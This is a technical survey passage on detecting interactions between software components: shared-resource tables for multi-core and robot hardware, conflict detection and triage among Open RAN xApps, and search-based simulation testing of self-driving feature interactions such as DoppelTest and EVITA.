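Aviation comes closest to making a resource table compulsory. Under AMC 20-193, guidance from the European and American regulators, developers should identify the resources that programs on a multi-core processor share and ensure that demand for them never exceeds capacity. Lesage and colleagues identify shared resources with PML, a modelling language that describes the processors that start requests, the buses that carry them, and the memories and devices that respond to them. A program then searches the model for requests whose paths meet.

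*Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) applies PML to a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. The search identified the shared cache, bus and main memory, as an engineer would expect. It also identified the small private caches that each belong to a single processor core, which an engineer who relied on the word "private" would have missed. Whatever is in a core's private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core pushes data out of the shared cache, the private copy may disappear too.

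The search depends on the quality of the hardware description. Khelassi and colleagues represented the board's GPU as a single block, partly because they lacked documentation. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of processors and targets, but analysts can reduce it by treating identical units alike.

### Entries that are missing or too coarse

Listing shared resources can't reveal conflicts over resources missing from the list, and some are easy to forget. Grover and colleagues describe several in robots. Sensors write data directly into memory in bursts, and the hardware often gives them priority, so a model may stall even when the average bandwidth looks sufficient. ROS 2 may copy and convert messages between components, which can make the delay up to 50 percent longer than with directly shared memory. Components can also conflict through heat. When several processors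 work hard for a long time, the chip slows down to avoid overheating, and in one case the models' speed fell by as much as 60 percent. A delivery robot could pass every test in its first ten minutes and still miss deadlines after an hour in the sun.

One row per component may also be too coarse. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measures robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. On one small computer, memory bandwidth limited the steps that generate the movements. Interpreting the images depended more on how efficiently the GPU's kernels ran, and preparing them depended on the CPU. The same model can therefore compete with different components at different moments, so an accurate table would need a row for each stage.

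If a component is an AI agent that chooses its own tools, nobody can complete its row in advance. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that such agents need resource budgets because they generate their behaviour while they run. The table would then list a limit that the system enforces instead of a forecast of the agent's resource use.

### Links without strengths

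Listing a physical link is of little use without knowing how strong it is. If 10 watts of the GPU's heat leak into the delivery robot's cargo box, and the box loses 2 watts for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, that heat alone would eventually warm the box by 5 °C. If only 1 watt leaks in, the box would warm by only 0.5 °C, but the list would show the same link.

In smart-home experiments, Ozmen and colleagues recorded which of 14 devices affected which of six sensed quantities, and found 24 effects among the 84 combinations. They estimate that IoTMon, a program that links apps by their physical effects, would raise 18 false alarms in this house even if it were given all 24 effects. For example, an oven warms a room, but not enough to trigger a temperature rule by itself.

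Measurements can add the strength of each conflict, which the list lacks. Khelassi and colleagues propose a matrix of how much each pair of tasks slows down when run together. Filling it in requires experiments or a prediction model trained on their results, so this method goes beyond listing.

### The same table for different models

Even a detailed table of shared resources will not show that one model relies on another model's errors. Suppose the robot's pedestrian detector places people 0.3 metres closer than they are, and the avoider keeps the robot one metre from the reported position. The robot therefore passes people at 1.3 metres. When the detector's team corrects the error, the robot starts passing them at one metre, and some pedestrians may step back in alarm. The correction changes no entry in the table, as with the two disparity models.

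## A tested case of AI applications in mobile radio networks

Researchers have built lists of goals and resources into software that controls mobile phone networks. Their experiments test in practice which interactions such lists can reveal.

The radio access network is the part of a phone network that connects phones to base stations. For decades, a base station was a closed product from one of a few suppliers, and the operator's staff retuned its settings by hand from time to time. Open RAN is an architecture that splits the base station into parts with standard connections, so an operator can combine parts from different suppliers. It also adds a controller on which the operator can install control applications from any supplier. An xApp is a control application that adjusts the network's settings every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, often using machine learning.

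One xApp may lower a base station's transmit power to save electricity, while another raises it to improve coverage. A third may move phones out of crowded cells (a cell is the area that one base station or antenna serves). Different companies can build and test these xApps separately, but they all adjust the same network.

The problem is older than Open RAN. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 4G networks, where automatic functions with different aims could change the same setting one after another. The problem is likely to grow because more than 50 independent suppliers are now building applications for these controllers, and a dense network may eventually run hundreds of xApps.

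### The controller's tables

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a controller that keeps three tables. A parameter is a setting that an xApp can change, and a measure is a number that shows how well the network performs, such as the share of dropped calls.

| Table | What it links | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| P2X | Each parameter to the xApps that set it | Transmit power: energy saving, coverage |
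| P2K | Each parameter to the measures it affects | Antenna tilt: dropped calls |
| K2X | Each measure to the xApps responsible for it | Dropped calls: handover |

P2X is a resource model that covers only what the components change. K2X is close to a goal model because it records what each xApp is supposed to achieve. P2K contains facts about the world, which belong to D in the formula D, S ⊨ R.

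The controller also keeps two logs, one of recent parameter changes and one of measures that have missed their targets. It uses them to look for conflicts as follows:

1. A monitor compares every measure with its target and logs any that miss it.
2. A detector looks up which parameter an xApp changed most recently.
3. It searches the tables for a link between that parameter, the failing measure and the xApps involved.
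4. It sends the result to another program, which decides what to do.

The second step relies on a guess, because the most recent change may not be the cause. A small change in power may take seconds to cause failed handovers, in which the network fails to pass a phone from one cell to the next. If four xApps each change one setting every half second and the effect appears after five seconds, they will have made 40 changes by then. The cause may also lie outside the xApps, such as a crowd leaving a stadium.

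P2X is easy to fill in. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2024) explains that an xApp has to register with the controller before it can change a parameter or receive a measure. Registration also helps fill in K2X, although an xApp that receives a measure may not use it or be responsible for it.

P2K is much harder because a parameter's effects depend on traffic, buildings and the other settings. A modern cell has more than 2,000 parameters, so with 100 measures there are more than 200,000 possible links, and a registration form cannot show which of them are real.

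### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the Open RAN specifications, distinguishes three classes of conflict. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz define these classes by what the controller's tables contain.

In a **direct conflict**, two xApps request different values for the same parameter. For example, the coverage xApp might request 1 decibel more transmit power in a cell while the energy-saving xApp requests 1 decibel less. P2X lists both xApps under transmit power, so the operator can foresee the conflict before installing them.

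In an **indirect conflict**, one xApp changes a parameter that P2K links to another xApp's measure. For example, the coverage xApp tilts an antenna, and more calls drop near the edge of the cell. The handover xApp is responsible for limiting dropped calls but does not control the tilt. P2X shows no overlap between the two xApps, but the controller can find the conflict by following the links from tilt to dropped calls in P2K and from dropped calls to the handover xApp in K2X.

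In an **implicit conflict**, a measure changes in a way that P2K doesn't list. Suppose the load-balancing xApp adjusts a setting so that phones in a crowded cell are more likely to switch to neighbouring cells, while the energy-saving xApp lowers the power in those cells. The phones that move get a weak signal, some handovers fail, and the crowded cell doesn't empty as planned. If P2K links transmit power only to electricity use and signal strength in the same cell, the controller has no entry that connects the energy-saving xApp with the load in the crowded cell.

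Whether a conflict belongs to the last class, implicit conflicts, depends as much on what the table lists as on the network. Once an engineer adds a link from a cell's transmit power to its neighbour's load, the same events count as an indirect conflict. The controller can't predict an implicit conflict from its tables, and can only detect afterwards that a measure has missed its target for no listed reason.

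Zolghadr and colleagues define an implicit conflict differently, as a chain in which one xApp changes a measure that prompts another xApp to change a different parameter. A program can find such a chain in a complete set of tables by following the links. A high score for detecting such conflicts therefore doesn't mean that a program can find effects nobody has listed.

### Profiling each application in a sandbox

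PACIFISTA, a program for evaluating conflicts, adds measurements to the tables. It runs each xApp alone in a sandbox, a test network separate from the live one, and records which settings the xApp applies and how the measures respond. The resulting profile shows how often each quantity stays below any given value. PACIFISTA then compares the profiles of two xApps. Profiling 50 xApps takes 50 sets of test runs, whereas testing every pair together would take 1,225.

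It measures the distance between two profiles in two ways, by the largest vertical gap between their curves and by the average gap. Both distances range from 0 to 1. If one xApp keeps the power below 30 units 90 percent of the time and another does so 20 percent of the time, the gap at 30 units is 0.7.

Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, 2026) applied this to two xApps on Colosseum, a large radio network emulator. The test network had one base station and three moving phones, with radio conditions modelled on the centre of Rome. One xApp saved energy by giving the phones fewer resource blocks (small shares of the radio band), while the other gave them more to increase throughput (data delivered per second).

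For the phone with the most traffic, the largest gap between the two profiles was 0.99 for resource blocks but only 0.34 for throughput. The average gaps were 0.59 and 0.23. The xApps disagreed almost completely about the setting, yet the phone's service differed much less, because it often had enough resource blocks either way. P2X would have shown the disagreement but not how little it mattered. (One published figure must be wrong, though. For the amount of data waiting to be sent, the average gap is 0.16 and the largest gap is 0.13, which is impossible.)

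The researchers then used the separate profiles to predict what would happen with both xApps running. If the latest command always replaces the previous one, an xApp that acts more often determines the setting for more of the time. With τ for the time between an xApp's commands, its weight is

weight = (1/τ) / (sum of 1/τ over all the xApps)

If the energy saver acts every 2 seconds and the throughput xApp every 10, their weights are

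0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 and 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.17

The predicted profile is the average of the two separate profiles, using these weights. The next table shows the largest gap between the predicted and the actual profile when both xApps ran.

| Energy saver acts every | Throughput xApp acts every | Gap for resource blocks | Gap for throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 2 s | 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 |
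| 10 s | 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The throughput predictions are good enough to be useful. The gap of 0.45 for resource blocks is large, because the prediction of how often the setting stayed below some value was wrong by 45 percentage points. Brach del Prever and colleagues explain that the energy saver lowers the allocation step by step and always leaves enough for the current traffic. With the other xApp repeatedly raising the allocation, the energy saver seldom reached the low values it reached when it ran alone.

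The other xApp changed how the energy saver behaved, which a profile of the energy saver alone can't show. Brach del Prever and colleagues accept that the method may become less accurate when xApps respond strongly to each other's effects. Both xApps appear to follow simple fixed rules, changing the allocation by three resource blocks at a time. A learned xApp could be harder to predict, because another xApp may push the network into states that were rare in the learned xApp's training.

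Conflicts over a single setting can also do more damage than they did here. Wadud and colleagues cite sandbox tests in which an energy-saving xApp and a throughput xApp cut throughput by half once their decisions began to oscillate.

### Learning the missing links

A program might also learn the entries of P2K from records of the network. Zolghadr and colleagues tried this with GraphSAGE, a type of graph neural network, which is a network that processes items together with the items they are linked to. They used an invented system of four xApps, seven parameters (P₁ to P₇) and four measures (K₁ to K₄). Formulas such as these determine the measures:

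K₁ = 0.5 × exp(−(P₁ + 50)² / (2P₂)²)

K₃ = exp(−(P₄ + K₁)² / (2P₅)²)

P₁ and P₂ affect K₁, which affects K₃. P₁ also appears in the formula for K₂, which appears in the formula for K₄, so changing P₁ can affect all four measures.

The researchers chose parameter values at random, calculated the measures and trained a neural network to reproduce the data. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of quantities in the network's output and linked the pairs whose correlation was above 0.5. After adding the links from the xApps' registrations, they searched the result for the patterns that define each class of conflict. With 450 samples and 600 passes through the data, the program recovered every link and found every conflict.

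A perfect score on this system is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a live network. The true links were known in the test, so it was possible to see which cut-off recovered them. An operator would have to choose a cut-off without knowing the links. The parameters in the test also varied independently of the measures. In a live network, a coverage xApp raises the power when the signal is weak, so high power and weak signals will often occur together in the records. A program that relies on correlation could then report that higher power weakens the signal.

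In *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN*, Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler network on the same invented system. It typically needed 25 passes through the data to recover all the links, compared with 49 for GraphSAGE, and 15 to find all the implicit conflicts, compared with 208. It also selects the relevant links without a hand-picked cut-off. But its training target was the true table of links between parameters and measures, so an operator who could train it this way would already have P2K.

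GRAPHICA, a graph neural network described by Al Shami, Yan and Fapi (2025) in *O-RAN xApps Conflict Management using Graph Convolutional Networks*, classifies conflicts directly and identifies the xApp that caused each one, even when some classes are rare in the training data. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* that GRAPHICA was tested on synthetic data, with labels assigned by hand and each part of the network's state reduced to a yes or no. They doubt that results from such data apply to real networks.

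Wadud and colleagues likewise generated artificial conflicts among 5 to 50 xApps to train their classifiers, which they also tested in a simulation based on the positions of cell towers in Dublin. The classifiers were almost always right and 3.2 times as fast as fixed rules. The researchers used artificial data because most xApps are not open source, a test network may never produce the rarer conflicts, and operators can't deliberately cause failures for paying customers.

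Sharma and colleagues wanted to know what causes a measure to change, and by how much. They simulated one base station and one user on a video call 1,000 times, with random values for transmit power, bandwidth, resource blocks and the number of antennas. They trained a model to predict each measure from these four parameters, then used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from its inputs. If two parameters from different xApps contribute to the same measure, the xApps may be in indirect conflict.

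Power and bandwidth both affected spectral efficiency, the amount of data delivered for each unit of bandwidth. In the paper's units, the average effects were

1 decibel more power: +0.0025

1 megahertz more bandwidth: −0.0032

If these effects are additive, an xApp that widens the band by 10 megahertz cancels the gain from about 13 decibels of extra power. P2K lacks this kind of information about strength. However, these effects are averages, and they vary a lot between the simulated states. In most states, an extra decibel added only about 0.001.

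The method also missed the link between bandwidth and throughput, which any radio engineer would expect. Bandwidth contributed only 0.016 to throughput, compared with 0.547 for power. Sharma and colleagues think the large effect of power hid the effect of bandwidth. Another possible reason is that a single video call needs little bandwidth, and a cell full of people watching films might give a different result. Either way, a P2K table built from this experiment would have omitted a real link.

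In most of these experiments, the learned component was the detector. Neither Zolghadr and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues ran any xApps. Learned xApps do exist, and Sharma and colleagues describe COMIX, a system that settles direct conflicts between xApps trained by reinforcement learning to control power. But the high detection scores come from formulas, simulations and artificial labels, so they don't show how well a program would find conflicts between learned xApps from different companies. Wadud and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on the subject and found no labelled set of conflicts for such tests and no complete evaluation of a method for implicit conflicts.

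### Tolerating, deferring or mitigating a conflict

After detecting a conflict, the controller must decide whether to intervene, because some conflicts disappear by themselves and others do no harm. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) proposes a rule with three possible responses. The controller can tolerate the conflict and carry out both requests, defer the decision until the next measurement, or mitigate the conflict by reducing or blocking a request.

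They tested the rule on direct conflicts between a coverage xApp and an energy-saving xApp that set the same transmit power. The operator wants to protect the weakest phone signal in the cell. The unit of signal strength is the dBm, and the values are negative, so −90 dBm is stronger than −95. The controller predicts the next value with a simple sum:

predicted signal = current signal + requested increase − requested cut

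To find out how wrong this prediction can be, the researchers collected 180 errors from ten simulations. At least 95 percent were no larger than 3.36 decibels, and this became the error radius q. With T for the weakest acceptable signal, the rule is:

- **Tolerate** if the predicted signal minus q is at least T.
- **Mitigate** if the predicted signal plus q is below T.
- **Defer** in all other cases, for at most two control cycles of half a second each, and then mitigate.

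Suppose T is −95 dBm, the coverage xApp asks for 1 decibel more and the energy saver for 1 decibel less. The requests cancel, so the predicted signal equals the current one, and the two cut-offs are

−95 + 3.36 = −91.64 dBm

−95 − 3.36 = −98.36 dBm

| Current signal | Likely range of the next value | Decision | Change in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | −93.36 to −86.64 dBm | Tolerate | +1 and −1 dB, so none |
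| −95 dBm | −98.36 to −91.64 dBm | Defer | +1 dB |
| −102 dBm | −105.36 to −98.64 dBm | Mitigate | +1 dB |

While it defers, the controller withholds the power cut but allows the increase. If it has to mitigate, it allows as much of the cut as the error radius permits. Suppose the signal is −92.5 dBm and the controller has already deferred twice. The part of the 1-decibel cut that it can allow is

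−92.5 + 1 − 3.36 + 95 = 0.14 dB

or 14 percent.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz compared the rule with two alternatives in a simulated network of 13 base stations and 117 phones. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Policy | Throughput | Energy used | Decisions with a signal below −95 dBm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 68.40 Mbit/s | 4,512.7 J | 92.8% |
| Coverage always wins | 76.80 Mbit/s | 4,425.6 J | 78.5% |
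| Triage | 80.15 Mbit/s | 4,396.3 J | 58.2% |

Triage did best on all three measures, though the signal was still too weak more than half the time. It isn't clear why the signal improved, because in any given conflict the triage rule never sets the power higher than the policy that always favours coverage does. Earlier decisions may have changed which cells the phones were using.

Wadud and colleagues report 30 percent fewer unnecessary interventions, based on one selected run with 400 conflicts. The policy that always favours coverage intervened in all 400, while triage mitigated 280, deferred 101 and tolerated 19. But the controller also withholds the power cut during a deferral, so if deferrals count as interventions, the total falls only from 400 to 381, or by less than 5 percent. The comparison also doesn't establish which interventions were unnecessary, since that would require knowing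 what would have happened without each one.

The method's responses to conflicts depend heavily on how it is set up. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes an earlier version that weighed the cost of each intervention against its benefit. In simulations with four xApps, that version deferred 66.8 percent of conflicts and mitigated only 19.8 percent, compared with 70 percent for the newer rule.

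The rule's safety guarantee is narrower than the results table might suggest. If future prediction errors resemble past ones, at most 5 percent of them will exceed the radius, which restricts how often a tolerated conflict can let the signal fall below the limit. No tolerated conflict did so in the test, but the rule tolerated only about 5 percent of conflicts. A poor predictor makes the radius larger, so the rule can settle fewer cases without waiting. With the radius widened to 12 decibels, it could settle only 14 percent that way.

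Past errors are also a poor guide if the network changes. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) studied a controller that uses a digital twin, a running simulation of the network, to try out compromises between an energy-saving xApp and a coverage xApp. When the twin's predictions drifted by 10 decibels, a controller that always relied on the twin fell short of the best possible compromise by 11.19 points on average. The shortfall was 0.55 points for a controller that compared each prediction with the real outcome and returned to the best setting tried so far when the errors grew.

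### Vehicles and robots

An engineer could draw up the same three tables for a robot. In the delivery robot from the resource example, P2X would list both the path follower and the pedestrian avoider under steering, which is a direct conflict. If P2K records that the speech assistant's GPU use warms the cargo box, the assistant and the cooler are in indirect conflict. Without that entry, the conflict is implicit, and the engineer would first notice it when the food gets warm.

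The robot's tables would probably have more gaps. An xApp can reach the network only through the controller, so the controller has a complete record of which xApp sets which parameter. A robot's software has no such record of heat, noise or vibration. Designers could at least send all steering and braking commands through one program, which would also apply any rule for resolving conflicts.

A lack of measures is a bigger problem. The controller detects an implicit conflict only when some measure misses its target. A phone network has many such measures because it continuously counts dropped calls, failed handovers and hundreds of other things. A delivery robot doesn't count pedestrians who step back in alarm, so all its measures may be on target even when it passes people too closely.

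Waiting for more evidence is also riskier on the road. The triage rule may defer a decision for a second. In a radio network, that delay might make a phone call harder to hear, whereas a car at 54 km/h moves 15 metres in that time. Engineers would need either a much shorter limit or a safe action for the car to take while it waits, such as slowing down. They also can't fill in P2K by setting a real car's steering and braking at random, as the researchers did with simulated radio parameters, so they would depend on a simulator that includes the relevant physics.

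PACIFISTA's profiles may be more useful to robot builders than the tables, because a new version of a component can have a different profile even when its table entries stay the same. For a humanoid robot, engineers could record how strongly each new walking controller shakes the body and compare this with the shaking present when the arm controller was trained. They would still have to test the two controllers together, since arm movements may change how the robot walks.

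## Finding interactions by testing components together

Engineers can use a list or a table to identify two components that might affect each other, but they have to run them together to find out whether they do, and how much. In the simplest experiment, they switch each component on and off and compare the results.

### The on/off measure

Suppose a robot's camera program must process every image by a deadline, and two other components, a speech assistant (A) and a route planner (B), can run beside it. An engineer replays the same recording four times and counts the late images.

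| Running beside the camera program | Late images |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| A | 2% |
| B | 2% |
| A and B | 15% |

With L for the failure rate, the interaction is

I = L(A,B) − L(A) − L(B) + L(neither)

15 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 12 percentage points

L(A) and L(B) both include the 1 percent of images that are late even without either component. Subtracting both rates removes that 1 percent twice, so the formula adds it back once. Each component alone adds 1 percentage point, so the engineer would expect 3 percent of images to be late with both components, but 15 percent are. The calculation for the audio-streaming service has the same form, with listeners instead of late images: 80 − 85 − 85 + 100 = 10.

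Each rate varies by chance, so the estimate of I combines the errors of all four. With 1,000 images per row, the margin of error for I is about 2.6 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 8. Late images tend to come in bursts, which makes the true margins wider.

Some components can't be switched off. A car detector that gets no distances has nothing to work on, for example. The engineer can compare two versions instead and count the old one as "off" and the new one as "on". In the earlier example of a car and a cyclist, the computed gap is exact with two old distance models or two new ones, and wrong by two metres with one of each:

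0 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −4 metres

The negative sign means that the two corrections together do better than their separate effects predict. But the sign depends on which version of each component the engineer counts as "on". If the old cyclist model is "on", the same four measurements give +4, so it is safer to report all four results along with I.

### When addition is the wrong baseline

The formula assumes that the effects of two components add up unless the components interact. This can't hold at high failure rates. Suppose A alone makes 60 percent of the images late, B alone also makes 60 percent late, and none are late without them. Addition predicts 120 percent. If A and B cause delays independently, an image is on time only when it escapes both, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. So 84 percent are late, and the formula gives

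84 − 60 − 60 + 0 = −36 percentage points

as if the components had helped each other. At low rates the choice hardly matters. In the first example, independence predicts 2.99 percent instead of 3.

Deadlines cause a different problem. Suppose a task takes 40 milliseconds, must finish within 60, and takes 15 milliseconds longer when it runs alongside either A or B.

| Running beside the task | Time taken | Late |
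|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 ms | 0% |
| A | 55 ms | 0% |
| B | 55 ms | 0% |
| A and B | 70 ms | 100% |
| **Interaction** | **0 ms** | **100 points** |

Together, A and B cause missed deadlines that neither causes alone, even though the delay they add is just the sum of their separate delays. They therefore interact when the effect is measured in missed deadlines, but not when it is measured in milliseconds. Missed deadlines matter more for safety, but the times explain them and would also let an engineer predict the effect of adding a third component.

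### Why testing every pair is not enough

Combinatorial testing is a way to choose which few of the many possible combinations to test. Its most common form, pairwise testing, covers all four states of every pair of components at least once (both on, both off, and each on without the other). Each test covers many pairs at once, so the number of tests grows slowly as components are added. Eight well-chosen tests are enough for 28 components, the number of learned models in Apollo.

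Pairwise testing can miss an effect that needs three components. Suppose a memory delivers 100 GB/s and each of three components needs 40.

| Components on | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 GB/s | Passes |
| A and B | 80 GB/s | Passes |
| A and C | 80 GB/s | Passes |
| B and C | 80 GB/s | Passes |
| A, B and C (not tested) | 120 GB/s | Would fail |

The first four rows cover every state of every pair, and all of them pass.

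An obvious fifth test, with everything on, would catch this failure, but some failures occur only when a component is off. For example, the heater that had trained beside a cooler overheated its room only once the cooler stopped running. Eight tests can't cover every combination of states for every set of three components out of 28.

Testers have to vary the situation as well as which components run, because most of a driverless car's components run all the time and conflict only in certain traffic or weather. There are far too many possible situations to list.

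### Searching for bad situations

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tests of single components, which need few resources but miss interactions, from tests of the whole system, which can capture them. A scenario for a whole-system test specifies the road, the weather and what the other road users do. Each of these involves parameters with many possible values, such as a pedestrian's starting point and speed.

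In search-based testing, an algorithm chooses the values:

1. It creates some scenarios at random.
2. It runs each one in a simulator and scores how close the car came to a failure, for example by its smallest distance from a pedestrian.
3. It keeps the most promising scenarios, combines them and changes some of their values.
4. It runs the new scenarios and repeats the process until time runs out.

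The score lets the algorithm learn from tests that the car passed. If the car missed a pedestrian by half a metre, a small change to the scenario may produce a collision. Naziri and Stocco (*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025) extracted such near misses from longer simulations and altered the nearest vehicle's type or steering. This exposed more than twice as many additional failures as starting from randomly chosen moments.

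The score can also be an on/off comparison. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares the same scenario with and without a sensor fault, and searches for scenarios in which the fault brings the car much closer to a collision. The same method could be used to search for the largest value of *I*, though it would need four runs per scenario instead of two.

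A search algorithm is designed to find scenarios that cause failures, so the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate. For example, 50 collisions in 500 searched scenarios don't imply that a car crashes in a tenth of its journeys. To use these scenarios with the on/off formula, an engineer has to run the same set in all four conditions.

### The 2018 study of four driving features

An early study of this kind is by Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*. They tested two versions of a self-driving system from the company IEE. Both had the same four features:

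- adaptive cruise control;
- traffic sign recognition;
- pedestrian protection, which brakes for people;
- emergency braking, which brakes for other objects.

All four can command the brakes and the accelerator. A separate integration program selects which command to carry out, and the two versions of the system had different rules for selecting it. In one conflict, the car ahead speeds up to get through an orange light. Cruise control sends a command to accelerate and follow it, while sign recognition sends a command to brake for the coming red. The right choice depends on whether the car can still stop safely, given its speed, the weather and the car behind.

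The search varied the starting positions and speeds of the car, the car ahead and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign, and the density of the fog. It pursued a separate objective for each combination of a branch in the integration program (one path through its rules) and a safety requirement, such as "no collision with pedestrians". The score for each objective ran from 3 down to 0:

| Score | What has happened |
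|---|---|
| Above 2 | The program hasn't yet used this branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It has used the branch, but hasn't overruled the responsible feature in an unsafe way |
| Above 0, up to 1 | It has overruled the feature unsafely, for example by braking less than the feature asked |
| 0 | The car has also violated the requirement |

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared this search with two simpler ones. The first aimed only to execute every branch. The second also looked for violations, but ignored whether the program had overruled a feature. They ran each search 20 times on each system, for 12 hours per run.

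| Search objectives | Failures found, system 1 | Failures found, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Use every branch and violate requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both, plus unsafe overruling | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every search ran every branch of the integration program, including the search that found an average of 0.4 failures. A team that stops testing once every line of code has run could miss nearly all of these interactions.

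The researchers counted a failure only if the car violated a requirement with all four features on and met it in the same scenario with only the responsible feature on. This on/off test rules out ordinary faults in a single feature. They also showed four randomly chosen failures to IEE's engineers, who hadn't known about any of them and agreed that interactions were the cause.

Many earlier methods checked the features' designs mathematically, and most of those could find only interactions between pairs of features. The 2018 search can also find interactions among three or more. It doesn't need to see inside the features, so it would work with learned ones. However, it needs access to the integration program's code, and it looks only for failures in which that program makes the wrong choice, so it would not detect two features slowing each other down.

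### The same software in every car

The 2018 tests each had only one self-driving car, so they couldn't reveal problems that arise when automated vehicles predict each other's behavior. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, by Huai, Chen and colleagues, describes DoppelTest, a search program that puts a copy of the same software in every car. If two cars collide, the software must have done something wrong in at least one of them.

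In 240 hours of testing Apollo 7.0 on a map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, DoppelTest found 165 violations. In 42 of them, a simulated pedestrian had walked into a slow car that had the right of way. The other 123 revealed errors in Apollo, which the researchers sorted into eight types. For comparison, they spent another 240 hours testing one Apollo car among scripted vehicles that ignored it. All 1,109 resulting collisions were the scripted vehicles' fault, and in 1,097 of them the scripted vehicle hit the Apollo car from behind.

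The most complicated case involved three Apollo cars:

1. The first car has stopped in its lane, and the second starts to go around it through the oncoming lane.
2. The second car sees the third coming towards it and stops on the centre line to give way.
3. The third car treats the second as a stationary obstacle, starts to go around it, finds the first car in the way and also stops on the centre line.
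4. The second car sees that the third has stopped, so it goes back to returning to its own lane.
5. By now the first car is driving again at 10 metres per second, and the second car hits it.

Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, except that the second car doesn't check the lane it is returning to. This collision needed three cars, but two are enough to produce all eight types of error, including this one.

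Of the 123 violations, 40 would probably have happened with a single car on an empty road. In 33 of these, a car rolled slowly past a stop sign, in 5 it ignored a red light, and in 2 it failed to find a route. Repeating the scenarios with the other cars removed would have shown which violations depended on interactions between cars, but Huai and colleagues didn't do this.

### EVITA, step by step

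DoppelTest rewards scenarios that contain violations, so it can keep finding the same violations. EVITA, a four-step method that Cavaleri and colleagues published in July 2026, instead looks for many kinds of interaction, on the expectation that collisions will follow.

EVITA detects that Apollo has changed its plan by reading the message Apollo sends when it replans its path. FrenetiX, the other planner in the study, makes a new plan in every cycle whether or not anything has changed, so EVITA compares each plan with the previous one and adds up the distances between the two planned positions at each future moment. If the positions differ by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 metres, for example, the total is 2 metres. EVITA counts the plan as changed if the total is above a threshold.

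EVITA then looks for a possible cause of the change. Apollo's message includes a reason, such as a vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. FrenetiX gives no reason, so EVITA checks whether another vehicle was within a safety distance.

EVITA classifies each change in the car's plan by comparing where the old and new plans end. If the new plan ends further back and to the left, the car now plans to slow down and move left. There are eight such directions. EVITA records each change on an interaction map, a grid whose cells show the direction and size of the change. Empty cells stand for kinds of interaction that the tests haven't yet produced.

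EVITA starts with ten random scenarios and evolves them by changing the cars' starting positions, speeds and destinations, the number of cars, and the timing of the traffic lights. It favours scenarios that have many interactions, contain different kinds of interaction from earlier scenarios, and use few cars, because failures that involve fewer cars are easier to understand.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest by running both on Apollo with the Sunnyvale map. They counted two collisions as distinct if they differed in the part of the car hit, the relative speed or the angle.

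| | EVITA | DoppelTest |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 53 | 30 |
| Distinct collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Number of interactions | Similar | Similar |
| Kinds of interaction | Slightly fewer | Slightly more |

(The settings list a search time of 24 hours for Apollo. But EVITA ran 470 to 570 scenarios at 76 to 92 seconds each, which comes to about 12 hours, the figure in the text.)

On this map, as the last two rows show, EVITA covered slightly fewer kinds of interaction than DoppelTest but found more than three times as many distinct collisions. This doesn't fit Cavaleri and colleagues' conclusion that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Something else must have helped, perhaps the way EVITA generates or selects scenarios. EVITA's cars can start at speed while DoppelTest's start from rest, which could have contributed, but the researchers report that the results held when they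 repeated EVITA's tests from rest.

The tests with FrenetiX fit the explanation better. On five maps of highways and suburban roads, EVITA produced more interactions, more kinds of interaction and more distinct collisions than DoppelTest.

All the cars in a test ran the same planner, so the study provides little evidence about how one company's cars will react to another's. The Apollo tests also extend DoppelTest's framework, which gives each car the exact positions of the others instead of simulated camera images. If EVITA's tests work the same way, they leave out the models that detect obstacles, which are among Apollo's main learned components.

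### Finding the cause

EVITA can misidentify the cause of a car's change of plan. If a FrenetiX car changes lanes because its route requires it while another car is close by, EVITA counts the lane change as a reaction to that car. Cavaleri and colleagues inspected a sample and judged that such errors had little effect on their results. A rough measure may be good enough for guiding a search, but an engineer who wants to repair the software needs a better one, and could get it by running the scenario again without the suspected car. If the plan still changes at the same moment, that car was not the cause.

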